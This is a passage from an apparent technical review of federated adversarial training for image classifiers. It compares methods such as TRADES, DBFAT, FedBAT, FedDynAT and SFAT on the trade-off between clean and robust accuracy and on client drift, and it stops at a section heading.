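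More training data would not help, because the conflict lies in the distribution itself. But the theorem does not show that photographs behave like this task. People recognise a cat after tiny changes to the pixels, which suggests that an accurate and robust classifier for photographs exists. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks may rely on fragile features even where a robust alternative exists, so adversarial training could still reduce accuracy by stopping them from using those features. In their experiments, adversarial training improved clean accuracy on MNIST when there were few training images, since the altered images served as extra data. With the full training sets, it reduced clean accuracy.

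### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The natural error is the share of inputs that the model misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where a permitted change to the input can change the model's answer. If a model misclassifies 15 of 100 images and an attacker can make it misclassify 30 of the other 85, the natural error is 15%, the boundary error is 30%, and their sum, the robust error, is 45%.

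Reducing one part can increase the other. In an example from the same paper, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the labels alternate in stripes of width $\varepsilon$. A classifier that labels every stripe correctly has no natural error, but every number is within $\varepsilon$ of a stripe with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts +1 is wrong half the time, but changing the input can't change its prediction, so its robust error is only 50%.

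TRADES, the training method that came out of this analysis, gives each part of the error its own term in the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x), y\big) + \beta \max_{\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f(x), f(x')\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers on unaltered images. The second penalises any difference between the model's output for an image and its output for the worst altered version, whatever the label. PGD adversarial training has a single term, $L(f(x'), y)$, and no such dial. (Zhang, Xing and colleagues write $1/\lambda$ for the weight $\beta$.)

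They varied $\beta$ on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, a medium-sized image classifier, and attacked the results with 20 steps of PGD.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

As robustness grows, each further gain comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowered clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raised robust accuracy by 18.2 points, while going from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raised robust accuracy by only 6.0. On MNIST, clean accuracy fell by a quarter of a point over the whole range.

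### How much of the loss is avoidable

Some of the accuracy loss may come from too little data or poor training methods. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) studies robust self-training, in which an ordinarily trained model labels extra, unlabelled data that is then added to the adversarial training set. The paper proves that this removes the trade-off in linear regression without noise. The proof shows that a trade-off seen with limited data need not be permanent, but it does not establish that the method would remove the trade-off in image classification, which is a very different setting.

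Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Alignment*, studied CIFAR-10 training images so near the decision boundary that an attacker needed less than a tenth of the usual $\varepsilon$ to flip them. Training with much smaller perturbations to these images, or none, barely changed the final robustness, and a suitable small perturbation improved clean accuracy. Using smaller perturbations on the remaining images seriously reduced robustness. Standard adversarial training therefore seems to give up some clean accuracy on boundary images for almost no gain in robustness.

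A better loss function can also improve clean and robust accuracy at once. On CIFAR-100, the ADV-COMP-SUM loss from *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) outperformed TRADES by 2.5 points in clean accuracy and 1.1 points in robust accuracy with the same large network.

Larger models and more training data have done more to reduce the trade-off. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison has a clean accuracy of 93.6% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 75.3%. According to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025), robustness on CIFAR-10 grows with model size and the amount of synthetic training data, but levels off near 90%, partly because some of the altered images fool people too. That ceiling must be a projection, since the best model reaches only 75%. If it is right, the unavoidable part of the loss on CIFAR-10 is fairly small. However, a federation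 of phones or hospitals can't easily use this remedy, because it requires very large networks and many extra images.

### Separating the two costs in federated training

Zhang, Li and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 models with and without adversarial training, on both IID and non-IID data, so the accuracy lost to adversarial training can be separated from the accuracy lost to non-IID data. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round. They tested their own method, DBFAT, along with PGD training (plain FAT), TRADES, and two other losses from centralized training, adversarial logit pairing (ALP) and AVMixup. ALP is PGD training with a penalty on the difference between the model's raw outputs for the altered and unaltered image. AVMixup trains on blends of an image and an exaggerated adversarial version of it, with softened labels.

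| Training | Clean, IID | Clean, non-IID | Loss from non-IID data | AutoAttack, IID | AutoAttack, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.80% | 61.10% | 17.7 | 1.23% | 1.28% |
| PGD | 58.75% | 15.27% | 43.5 | 22.09% | 8.63% |
| ALP | 63.23% | 32.91% | 30.3 | 23.97% | 15.83% |
| TRADES | 68.58% | 46.30% | 22.3 | 20.89% | 17.85% |
| AVMixup | 70.28% | 48.23% | 22.1 | 22.25% | 19.43% |
| DBFAT | 72.21% | 52.24% | 20.0 | 24.25% | 21.20% |

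With IID data, PGD training lowered clean accuracy by 20.1 points compared with ordinary training, TRADES by 10.2 and DBFAT by 6.6. Non-IID data lowered the accuracy of ordinary training by 17.7 points. If the two losses simply added up, PGD training on non-IID data would have reached about 41%. It reached 15.3%, a further loss of 25.8 points. This further loss was only 4.6 points for TRADES and 2.3 for DBFAT, so most of the collapse under PGD came from the training method and cannot be a necessary consequence of robustness on non-IID data.

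The collapse did not bring any robustness either. A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label scores 10%, whether or not the images are attacked. The PGD-trained model did little better, scoring 15.3% on unaltered images and 13.0% under PGD-20. It resembles the classifier in the stripes example that always outputs +1.

Training can fail in this way even with almost no skew. Hossain, Fime and Imteaj (2026), in *When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt*, ran plain FAT on nearly IID data from SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The model was 22.2% accurate on unaltered images and 22.9% under PGD. About a fifth of the test images show the digit 1, so a model that always predicted "1" would do nearly as well.

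### Two figures for the same baseline

The clean accuracy of 46.84% mentioned earlier for plain FAT on non-IID data comes from a second comparison by Zhang, Li and colleagues. The first comparison has 15.27%, most likely because it split the data more unevenly. The two nearly agree on IID data, at 57.99% and 58.75%. On non-IID data, all four defences that appear in both score lower in the first, by 31.6 points for PGD training, 23.3 for ALP, 14.6 for TRADES and 12.9 for AVMixup.

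The experiments used both Dirichlet sampling, with a parameter of 0.5, and sharding, in which each client holds a fixed number of classes. The CIFAR-10 figures in both comparisons are reported without the split that produced them, so the explanation is still a guess.

Other experiments suggest that 46.84% is more typical. Hossain and colleagues measured 47.1% for plain FAT on CIFAR-10 even with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, which skews the data much more than 0.5 does. The loss of 43.5 points is therefore better evidence that plain FAT can fail than of how much it usually loses on non-IID data.

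The comparison with the higher figure also varies the federated algorithm. FedProx, FedNova and Scaffold are successors to FedAvg that try to limit client drift or its effects. For non-IID data, the table shows clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy averaged over four attacks. This version of MMA trains on the altered image if the model classifies the original correctly, and otherwise on the original.

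| Local training | FedAvg | FedProx | FedNova | Scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 46.8 / 26.8 | 48.0 / 27.5 | 47.0 / 26.5 | 42.4 / 27.2 |
| ALP | 56.2 / 28.8 | 55.8 / 29.1 | 55.8 / 29.2 | 48.3 / 26.6 |
| TRADES | 60.9 / 27.1 | 61.1 / 27.9 | 60.3 / 28.8 | 59.5 / 27.8 |
| MMA | 59.7 / 28.6 | 60.2 / 28.1 | 61.0 / 28.5 | 61.5 / 28.1 |
| AVMixup | 61.2 / 28.6 | 61.5 / 28.3 | 62.0 / 28.1 | 61.9 / 28.8 |

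The choice of local loss mattered much more than the choice of federated algorithm. Replacing PGD training with TRADES under FedAvg raised clean accuracy by 14 points, while replacing FedAvg with FedProx raised it by one point. Across all 20 combinations, clean accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%, but robust accuracy stayed between 26.5% and 29.2%. The models with 20 points less clean accuracy were slightly less robust than most of the others, so robustness did not increase at a fixed rate as clean accuracy fell.

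Reducing the skew in clients' data can also improve both clean and robust accuracy. In the experiments of *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness* (2025), both rose when each client added a shared set of IID images to its own non-IID data. This requires data that the owners are willing to share.

### DBFAT

DBFAT (decision boundary based federated adversarial training) changes the local loss in two ways and leaves the server's averaging unchanged. Zhang, Li and colleagues wanted clients to make better use of their few images and to retain what the averaged model has learned from other clients' images.

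The first change gives more weight to images near the decision boundary. The client runs PGD on each image and counts the steps $d_i$ until the model misclassifies it. An image that needs few steps is close to the boundary. In a batch of $m$ images, image $i$ gets the weight

$$\rho_i = 1 - \frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} d_j}$$

In a batch of four images that need 1, 1, 2 and 6 steps, the weights are 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4.

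The second change pulls the client's model towards the global model, meaning the averaged model that the server sent out. The full loss for an image is

$$\rho \cdot \text{CE}\big(f^{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}}), y\big) + \beta \cdot \text{KL}\big(f^{\text{loc}}(x_{\text{adv}})\,\big\|\,f^{\text{glo}}(x)\big)$$

Here CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The client's model $f^{\text{loc}}$ receives the altered image, the global model $f^{\text{glo}}$ receives the original, and the loss grows with the difference between their predictions. TRADES also compares predictions on altered and original images, but takes both from a single model. If a client has mostly cats and dogs, its model soon becomes worse at recognizing ships, and its own predictions on unaltered images are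 then a poor target. The global model's predictions also reflect the clients that have ships. The client already holds the global model, so the KL term needs no extra communication and only one extra forward pass per batch.

The ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, used non-IID data and averaged robust accuracy over four attacks.

| Version | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust | Fashion-MNIST, clean | Fashion-MNIST, robust |
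|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full DBFAT | 52.16% | 27.80% | 75.89% | 59.63% |
| Without the weights | 48.44% | 25.89% | 72.35% | 56.34% |
| Without the pull | 51.04% | 26.84% | 73.96% | 58.23% |

The weights appear to matter more than the pull, which is hard to reconcile with the formula for the weights, because it makes them almost equal in a batch of ordinary size. If half of 64 images need one step and the other half need ten, the weights are 0.997 and 0.972. A difference of 2.5% between images is unlikely to raise clean accuracy by 3.7 points. The batches may have been very small, or the code may scale the weights differently. The gain may also be partly chance, and the paper doesn't report the spread over repeated runs.

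The last row also suggests that 46.8% is the more credible of the two figures for PGD training. Without the pull, DBFAT is just PGD training with weights, and it reached 51.0%. Such mild weights could plausibly have added four points to a baseline of 46.8%, but hardly 36 points to one of 15.3%.

Wang and colleagues describe a long-running disagreement in centralised training over whether images near the decision boundary deserve more or less emphasis. Their experiments favour treating these images more gently, whereas DBFAT gives them more weight in the loss. The results do not directly contradict each other, because Wang and colleagues changed the size of the perturbation rather than the image's weight. Even so, it is doubtful that DBFAT's extra robustness comes from its emphasis on boundary images.

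The effect of $\beta$ on Fashion-MNIST is clearer.

| $\beta$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61.02% | 45.28% |
| 1 | 65.43% | 42.33% |
| 1.5 | 74.93% | 44.08% |
| 2 | 75.59% | 47.83% |
| 4 | 81.73% | 37.36% |

In DBFAT, a larger $\beta$ raises clean accuracy, whereas in TRADES it lowers it. The $\beta$ term supplies the robustness in TRADES, while in DBFAT the first term does that and the $\beta$ term transfers the global model's knowledge of unaltered images. As $\beta$ increased from 0.5 to 2, clean accuracy rose by almost 15 points with no loss of robust accuracy, and a trade-off appeared only at 4. On MNIST, robust accuracy peaked at 53.2% with $\beta = 1.5$ and fell by half, to 26.6%, with $\beta = 4$, at nearly the same clean accuracy. The best value of $\beta$ therefore depends on the dataset.

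DBFAT still led on harder datasets, though sometimes narrowly. With non-IID CIFAR-100 data, it reached 48.3% clean accuracy and 22.5% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.6% and 19.5% for AVMixup. On a 12-class subset of ImageNet, it beat AVMixup by 1.8 points in clean accuracy and 0.2 points under AutoAttack.

### Hybrid training with self-adversarial distillation

*Federated Hybrid Training and Self-Adversarial Distillation* (Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues, 2024) also combines a change to the local loss with guidance from the other clients. Its method, FedBAT, trains on unaltered and altered images together, as Zizzo and colleagues did with their mixing ratio. The guidance is an average for each class, which the clients compute together.

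1. Each client randomly crops, flips or rotates its unaltered images and records their features, the numbers that the network computes just before its final decision.
2. It averages the features over its images of each class and sends these averages to the server along with its model.
3. The server averages them over the clients to get one vector $\bar{X}_j$ for each class $j$. Every client counts equally here, however many images of the class it has.
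4. In the next round, each client pulls the features of its altered images towards the shared vector for their class.

With $f^e$ for the part of the network that computes features and $\hat{x}_{\text{adv}}$ for a cropped, flipped or rotated adversarial image, the loss is

$$(1-\lambda)\,L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\, L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y) + \big\|f^e(\hat{x}_{\text{adv}}) - \bar{X}_y\big\|_2^2$$

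The name "self-adversarial distillation" refers to the last term. Distillation means training one model to imitate another, and here both models have the same architecture.

The main experiments used five clients, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 and, to save computation, only 10% of the images in most datasets. The table shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
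|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no defence | 58.1 / 1.2 | 79.2 / 10.3 | 84.9 / 0.1 |
| Plain FAT | 43.3 / 20.2 | 68.0 / 45.0 | 62.9 / 13.7 |
| TRADES | 44.5 / 20.2 | 66.9 / 45.5 | 62.2 / 13.6 |
| DBFAT | 44.3 / 19.8 | 69.6 / 46.0 | 63.9 / 13.4 |
| FedBAT | 46.0 / 20.7 | 73.4 / 50.3 | 66.7 / 15.5 |

FedBAT had the highest clean accuracy and robustness of the defences, by a wide margin on Fashion-MNIST and a narrow one on CIFAR-10. Plain FAT had lost 14.8 points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, and FedBAT recovered 2.7 of them.

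DBFAT's large advantage over plain FAT disappeared in this test. On CIFAR-10 it was one point ahead in clean accuracy and slightly behind under AutoAttack. Researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, which may explain part of the difference. The setting explains more of it, because non-IID data caused hardly any loss of accuracy for DBFAT to reduce. Plain FAT's clean accuracy was 43.7% with IID data and 43.3% with non-IID data. All five clients took part in every round and made only one pass over their data before their models were averaged, so the models had little opportunity to drift apart. Almost all the accuracy loss here came from adversarial training, whereas non-IID data caused most of plain FAT's loss in Zhang, Li and colleagues' main comparison.

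In the ablation on Fashion-MNIST, mixing in unaltered images raised clean accuracy from 68.0% to 71.8% and average robust accuracy over six attacks from 48.9% to 49.6%. Adding the pull towards the class averages raised these to 73.4% and 53.4%. The mixing therefore mainly improved clean accuracy, while the pull mainly improved robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the two components together raised average robust accuracy by only 0.7 points.

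As the altered images were given more weight relative to the unaltered ones, clean accuracy fell and robust accuracy rose, but both levelled off once the weights were equal. For CIFAR-10, Qiao, Adhikary and colleagues chose to give the altered images seven times the weight of the unaltered ones ($\lambda = 0.875$).

Another experiment used all the training images and 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round. On CIFAR-10, plain FAT reached 24.4% clean accuracy and 15.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while FedBAT reached 25.3% and 15.8%. Ordinary FedAvg was only 37.2% accurate after the same 100 rounds, so the training was too short to compare the methods at their best.

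### Teachers and masks

A client can also learn from a model trained beforehand. *Pre-trained Model Guided Mixture Knowledge Distillation for Adversarial Federated Learning* (Qiao, Le and colleagues, 2025) proposes that clients imitate this teacher's class probabilities on both unaltered and altered images. In a small test in *Towards Communication-Efficient Adversarial Federated Learning for Robust Edge Intelligence* (2025), a model that imitated its teacher only on unaltered images reached 56.8% clean accuracy but 3.2% robust accuracy. Imitation on adversarial examples improved robustness and reduced clean accuracy, so the choice of images for the teacher to label also involves a trade-off between the two.

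FAML, a method by Hossain and colleagues, uses meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly to new data. Like DBFAT, it has clients follow the global model, and its ablation on SVHN shows a weakness in this idea. A basic version reached 79.4% clean accuracy and 37.5% under PGD-20. When clients also had to match the global model's predictions on unaltered images, these fell to 77.1% and 34.4%. Hossain and colleagues attribute the drop to clients copying the global model's confident mistakes. Matching predictions on altered images as well made little difference. Adding a mask that ignores the global model's unreliable predictions then raised accuracy to 85.1% and 43.2%. DBFAT has no such mask, so following the global model could do harm in early rounds, when that model is still poor.

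The CIFAR-10 results cover three levels of label skew, and the table again shows clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy. CalFAT, which corrects the model's outputs for each client's mix of classes, was the strongest of the older methods on skewed data. FAML trained on 20% of the data and the other methods on all of it.

| Training | Dirichlet 0.05 | Dirichlet 0.3 | Dirichlet 10 (nearly IID) |
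|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT | 47.1 / 21.3 | 56.1 / 23.6 | 75.9 / 30.2 |
| TRADES | 40.2 / 20.2 | 54.3 / 23.9 | 74.3 / 31.1 |
| CalFAT | 61.0 / 25.7 | 70.0 / 26.8 | 74.2 / 30.3 |
| FAML | 62.3 / 26.5 | 70.6 / 27.6 | 77.8 / 32.5 |

Strong skew reduced clean accuracy by 28.8 points for plain FAT but only 13.2 for CalFAT, so here too the damage from non-IID data depended heavily on the method. TRADES did worse than plain FAT at every level of skew, although it had preserved clean accuracy so well in Zhang, Li and colleagues' experiments, so its advantage evidently depends on the set-up.

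FAML's lead over CalFAT is smaller than some of its results suggest. With the strongest skew, it was 5.8 points ahead under PGD but only 0.9 under AutoAttack. FAML's accuracy was also higher under BIM, which repeats FGSM in small steps, than under FGSM itself (45.0% against 37.4%). A repeated attack should do more damage than a single step, so the BIM figure probably overstates the model's robustness.

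FAML may also reduce the loss of clean accuracy by having fewer clients train on adversarial examples. In tests on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, described on the project page of *When Data is Scarce, Learn to Adapt* (2026), only one client trained on adversarial examples while the others trained normally. The resulting model was about as robust as one trained adversarially by every client, and it had higher clean accuracy.

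## Client drift and how to limit it

Client drift is the divergence of the clients' models from one another during local training. It is larger when the data are non-IID, because the clients then follow different gradients. This drift can make the average of their models less useful.

Shah et al. and Zhu et al. both argue that adversarial training increases drift, and that this added drift explains much of plain FAT's poor robustness on non-IID data. To limit it, Shah et al. propose FedDynAT, which reduces clients' local training as the rounds go on. Zhu et al. propose Slack federated adversarial training (SFAT), which changes the weights in the server's average.

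### Measuring drift

Zhu and colleagues measure drift as the mean of $\|\theta_k - \theta_s\|_2$ over the clients, where $\theta_k$ denotes client $k$'s parameters at the end of the round and $\theta_s$ the server's average. The two small classifiers from the earlier example, with weights $(2, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$, have the average $(1.5, 0)$. Each lies $\sqrt{0.5^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.12$ from it, so the drift is 1.12.

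This measure uses the same numbers that the server averages, but it has no natural scale. It doubles if every client moves twice as far without changing direction. It also counts a parameter that barely affects the model's output as much as one that affects it strongly.

Shah and colleagues instead use singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) to compare what the models compute. They feed the same images to two models and record how strongly each neuron responds to each image. A layer's responses span a space, and SVCCA measures how closely the main directions of that space correlate between the two models. A score of 1 means the two layers carry the same information, and a low score means high drift.

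A high SVCCA score between two networks does not guarantee that their average will be useful, because the score is unaffected by some differences, such as the order of neurons in a layer. If two neurons in a layer swap places along with their connections, the network computes the same function and the score stays at 1. But averaging the rearranged network with the original would blend unrelated neurons.

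### From different data to a worse average

The argument about adversarial training starts from ordinary federated learning, where clients with different data end up with different models. This much is well established. (*CalFAT* traces the divergence more specifically to the clients' class proportions.)

In plain FAT, each client then attacks its own model, but it is less clear how much the resulting examples differ between clients. Shah and colleagues think local training tunes them to each client's data and model, but this is a conjecture. A theorem by Xiong and colleagues limits how much the loss on the same adversarial example can differ between two clients' models. The limit is tighter when the clients have similar class proportions, so examples plausibly transfer well between similar clients. The theorem does not show that they transfer badly between dissimilar ones, because the difference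 in loss could be well below the upper limit.

Training on adversarial examples is thought to push the clients' models further apart. Shah and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with 50 local epochs per round and compared the models of two of their five clients. SVCCA similarity scores were generally lower for adversarial than for ordinary training, especially in layers near the output. Zhu and colleagues trained on SVHN with perturbation limits $\varepsilon$ from 1/255 to 4/255 and found that the distance between models grew with $\varepsilon$.

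The measurements show more drift but not its cause. Stronger attacks raise the loss and can produce larger gradients, so the models might move further apart whichever model the attack was aimed at. A direct test would have every client attack the shared model it received at the start of the round, then compare the drift with that of plain FAT. Neither paper reports such a test.

The last step in the argument is that more drift makes the averaged model less robust. Zhu and colleagues found that plain FAT's robust accuracy peaks and then declines while drift keeps growing. On CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and the last result was 6.3 points when training with $\varepsilon$ = 2/255, 11.2 points with 4/255 and 13.1 points with 8/255. These results fit the argument but show only a correlation. Some of the decline may instead come from robust overfitting, in which the model keeps improving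 on altered training images but gets worse on altered test images. This can also happen in centralised adversarial training, which involves no averaging.

### How much non-IID data costs

Shah and colleagues measured the loss from non-IID data with five clients and one local epoch per round. They used two networks on CIFAR-10, Network-in-Network (NIN) and VGG-9, and a smaller network on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten letters and digits. The table shows how many percentage points each network lost when the data changed from IID to non-IID.

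| Network and dataset | Clean accuracy, ordinary training | Clean accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 8.5 (87 to 78.5) | 7.5 (74.5 to 67) | 6 (42 to 36) |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 4 (90 to 86) | 6.5 (75 to 68.5) | 8 (44 to 36) |
| Small network, EMNIST | 4 (86.5 to 82.5) | 0 (84 to 84) | 14 (72 to 58) |

They concluded that non-IID data reduce both clean and robust accuracy much more under adversarial training. For clean accuracy, the table supports this only for VGG-9. NIN lost a point less with adversarial training than without it, and the EMNIST network lost nothing.

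The claim about robust accuracy is harder to check because the ordinarily trained models had no robustness to lose. As a rough comparison, adversarially trained models lost 14% to 19% of their robust accuracy with non-IID data, while ordinarily trained models lost 4% to 10% of their clean accuracy. Non-IID data therefore seem to reduce robust accuracy more than clean accuracy, even though adversarially trained models keep their clean accuracy about as well as ordinarily trained ones.

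The increase in communication is clearer. On non-IID CIFAR-10, NIN took about 300 rounds to converge with ordinary training and about 800 with adversarial training.

Clients can train for more local epochs per round to try to reduce the number of rounds needed. With 5 or 20 local epochs, robust accuracy rose much faster than with one and almost reached the level that one epoch had reached after 800 rounds, but then it fell. After 50 rounds with 20 local epochs, the model was 67.1% accurate on unaltered images, about the same as with one epoch at convergence, but its robust accuracy was 27.8% instead of 36%. With 50 local epochs, robust accuracy was 24.5%.

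### FedDynAT: less local training over time

FedDynAT starts with many local epochs, for speed, and reduces them before the decline sets in. In round $t$, each client makes

$$E_t = E_0\, \gamma^{\lfloor t/F \rfloor}$$

passes over its data, rounded to a whole number. The half-brackets round $t/F$ down, so the number of epochs shrinks by the factor $\gamma$ every $F$ rounds. With $E_0 = 50$, $\gamma = 0.5$ and $F = 5$, clients make 50 passes in each of the first five rounds, 25 in each of the next five, and only one from about round 30. Shah and colleagues justify this order with earlier research on centralised training, which found that adversarial examples made late in training matter most for the final model. Early drift should then do little lasting harm.

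The schedule also saves computation, using roughly 500 local epochs over 50 rounds, compared with 1,000 for a fixed 20 epochs per round.

FedDynAT combines the schedule with a penalty from FedCurv, an existing method for ordinary federated learning. (With a fixed number of local epochs, the penalty alone gives a method called FedCurvAT.) Client $k$ minimises its adversarial loss $L_k$ plus a charge for moving away from the other clients' latest models $\hat\theta_j$:

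$$L_k(\theta) + \lambda \sum_{j \neq k} (\theta - \hat\theta_j)^\top\, \text{diag}(\hat I_j)\, (\theta - \hat\theta_j)$$

Here $\text{diag}(\hat I_j)$ holds one number for each parameter, taken from the Fisher information, that measures how sensitive the model's predictions on client $j$'s data are to that parameter. If the number is 4 for one parameter and 0.1 for another, moving the first by 0.5 from client $j$'s value adds 4 × 0.25 = 1 to the penalty before multiplication by $\lambda$, while moving the second equally far adds 0.025. The client can therefore adapt parameters that barely affect the other clients' predictions. FedProx has a simpler penalty, $\frac{\mu}{2}\|\theta - \theta^t\|^2$, which gives equal weight to every parameter's distance from the shared model $\theta^t$. DBFAT pulls the client's predictions towards those of the shared model and does not penalize changes to the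 parameters directly.

The Fisher penalty helped most when local training was long. With five clients and a fixed 50 local epochs, it raised NIN's robust accuracy after 50 rounds from 24.5% to 32%, but VGG-9 gained only 1.4 points. The SVCCA scores, again for two clients, were higher with the penalty than without it, and higher still with FedDynAT.

The next table gives clean accuracy followed by robust accuracy for NIN with five clients. The third row uses the falling schedule without the Fisher penalty.

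| Method | After 50 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FAT | 67.1 / 27.8 | 64.9 / 35.0 |
| FedCurvAT | 66.6 / 31.0 | 65.8 / 35.2 |
| Falling schedule with FedAvg | 66.5 / 34.8 | 66.8 / 35.0 |
| FedDynAT | 66.6 / 35.3 | 66.8 / 35.9 |

FedDynAT leads by 7.5 points in robust accuracy at 50 rounds, but by only 0.9 points at 100. The schedule accounts for nearly all of the early lead, and the penalty adds half a point.

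Even the early lead may be exaggerated. Shah and colleagues ran plain FAT and FedCurvAT with 1, 5 and 20 local epochs and reported whichever run had the best clean accuracy. At 50 rounds, this was the run with 20 epochs, whose robustness had already declined. At 100 rounds, the reported clean accuracy is lower and the robust accuracy much higher, which suggests that a run with fewer epochs was selected instead. Such a run may well have had a robust accuracy above 27.8% at 50 rounds too. The server could also have kept the model from the round with the highest robust accuracy. This requires no new training method, only held-out data on which to attack the model, but the paper does not compare FedDynAT with this approach.

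Comparing methods by number of rounds also favours those with the penalty. A client has to upload its Fisher values, which depend on its private data, along with its parameters, and this doubles the size of each upload. Fifty rounds of FedDynAT therefore upload as much data as 100 rounds of plain FAT. At that equal volume, robust accuracy was 35.3% with FedDynAT and 35.0% with plain FAT, though FedDynAT was 1.7 points more accurate on unaltered images. The schedule without the penalty uses uploads more efficiently, since it reached 34.8% robust accuracy with half the upload volume.

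FedDynAT's advantage varied with the number of clients. With two clients, plain FAT was slightly more robust at 50 rounds and equally robust at 100. With ten, FedDynAT led by 7.1 points at 50 rounds and 7.9 at 100. The penalty also mattered more with ten clients, adding about two points to what the schedule achieved alone.

FedDynAT's clearest advantage is speed. With five clients, it needed 100 rounds to match the results of 800 rounds of plain FAT with one local epoch. On EMNIST it needed 50 rounds instead of 150. With ten clients on CIFAR-10, plain FAT with one local epoch had still not converged after 1,400 rounds. Tuning would offset some of this saving. Shah and colleagues searched for $\lambda$ between 0 and 100, chose 5 for CIFAR-10 and 0.01 for EMNIST with two clients, and raised it for more clients or more local epochs.

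### SFAT: more weight for low-loss clients

SFAT leaves local training unchanged and alters the average. After adversarial training, each client sends the server its parameters and its adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_k$. (The loss is an additional disclosure about the client's data.) The server sorts the $K$ clients by $\frac{N_k}{N}\mathcal{L}_k$, where $N_k$ is the number of images on client $k$ and $N$ is the total. It then gives more weight to the $\hat K$ clients at the bottom of the list. The objective is

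$$\mathcal{L}^\alpha = (1+\alpha) \sum_{k=1}^{\hat K} \frac{N_k}{N}\mathcal{L}_k + (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=\hat K+1}^{K} \frac{N_k}{N}\mathcal{L}_k$$

with the clients numbered in sorted order, $0 \le \alpha < 1$ and $\hat K \le K/2$. At $\alpha = 0$ this is the objective of plain FAT.

For larger $\alpha$, $\mathcal{L}^\alpha$ is a lower bound on the original objective. The original exceeds it by $\alpha$ times the difference between the total losses of the high-loss and low-loss clients. This difference cannot be negative, because at least half of the clients are in the high-loss group and each has a larger weighted loss than any client in the other group. Zhu and colleagues call this relaxation a slack. They reason that the inner maximisation of adversarial training increases the differences between clients, and that a slightly lower objective should reduce this effect.

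The server multiplies the chosen clients' averaging weights by $(1+\alpha)/(1-\alpha)$, then rescales all the weights to sum to one. With five equal clients, $\hat K = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/11$, the multiplier is 1.2. The lowest-loss client gets a weight of 1.2/5.2 = 0.231, and each of the others gets 1/5.2 = 0.192. The main CIFAR-10 experiments use $\alpha = 1/6$ with FedAvg, which gives weights of 0.259 and 0.185, and $\alpha = 1/11$ with FedProx and Scaffold.

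Rescaling the weights to sum to 1 removes most of the slack. Suppose the five losses are 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8, with a mean of 1.4. For $\alpha = 1/11$, the formula gives $\mathcal{L}^\alpha = 1.309$, but its weights add up to only 0.945. Rescaling them raises the value to 1.385. The server therefore minimises an objective very close to the original, with slightly more weight on whichever client has the lowest loss.

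SFAT's sorting rule multiplies each client's loss by its share of the data. When clients hold different amounts of data, a client with 1,000 images can have almost eight times the average loss of a client with 8,000 images and still rank below it in weighted loss. SFAT would therefore favour small clients, who don't necessarily have the best-fitting models.

In the main experiments, Zhu and colleagues ran 100 rounds on label-skewed data, using five clients for CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 20 for CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, clients trained for ten local epochs per round. The limit $\varepsilon$ was 4/255 for SVHN and 8/255 for the other datasets. Each cell shows plain FAT's accuracy, then SFAT's.

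| Dataset | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 58.13% → 63.36% | 32.56% → 37.14% | 29.17% → 31.66% |
| CIFAR-100 | 34.63% → 35.65% | 15.40% → 16.24% | 12.23% → 12.45% |
| SVHN | 91.52% → 91.26% | 68.98% → 72.04% | 66.59% → 68.89% |

On CIFAR-10, SFAT improved clean accuracy by 5.2 points and accuracy under PGD-20 by 4.6 points. Under AutoAttack, a stronger attack, accuracy rose by only 2.5 points on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on CIFAR-100. SFAT also helped on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs split across 455 clients in the experiment, where accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 22.2% to 24.1%.

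SFAT also helps when clients train with TRADES instead of PGD, raising accuracy under PGD-20 from 31.6% to 35.1%. It adds to the gains from Scaffold, which corrects each client's updates for the difference between its gradients and the average. On CIFAR-10, Scaffold alone raised AutoAttack accuracy from 29.2% to 31.0%, and adding SFAT raised it to 33.3%.

The figures for plain FAT probably come from its best round. If they came from its last round, the 13.1-point decline on CIFAR-10 would imply a peak of about 46% under PGD-20, far above the 38.2% that centralised adversarial training reached with the same network on all the data. SFAT therefore probably beats plain FAT even when plain FAT is stopped at its best round, which is a harder comparison than the one used for FedDynAT.

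### Does SFAT work by reducing drift?

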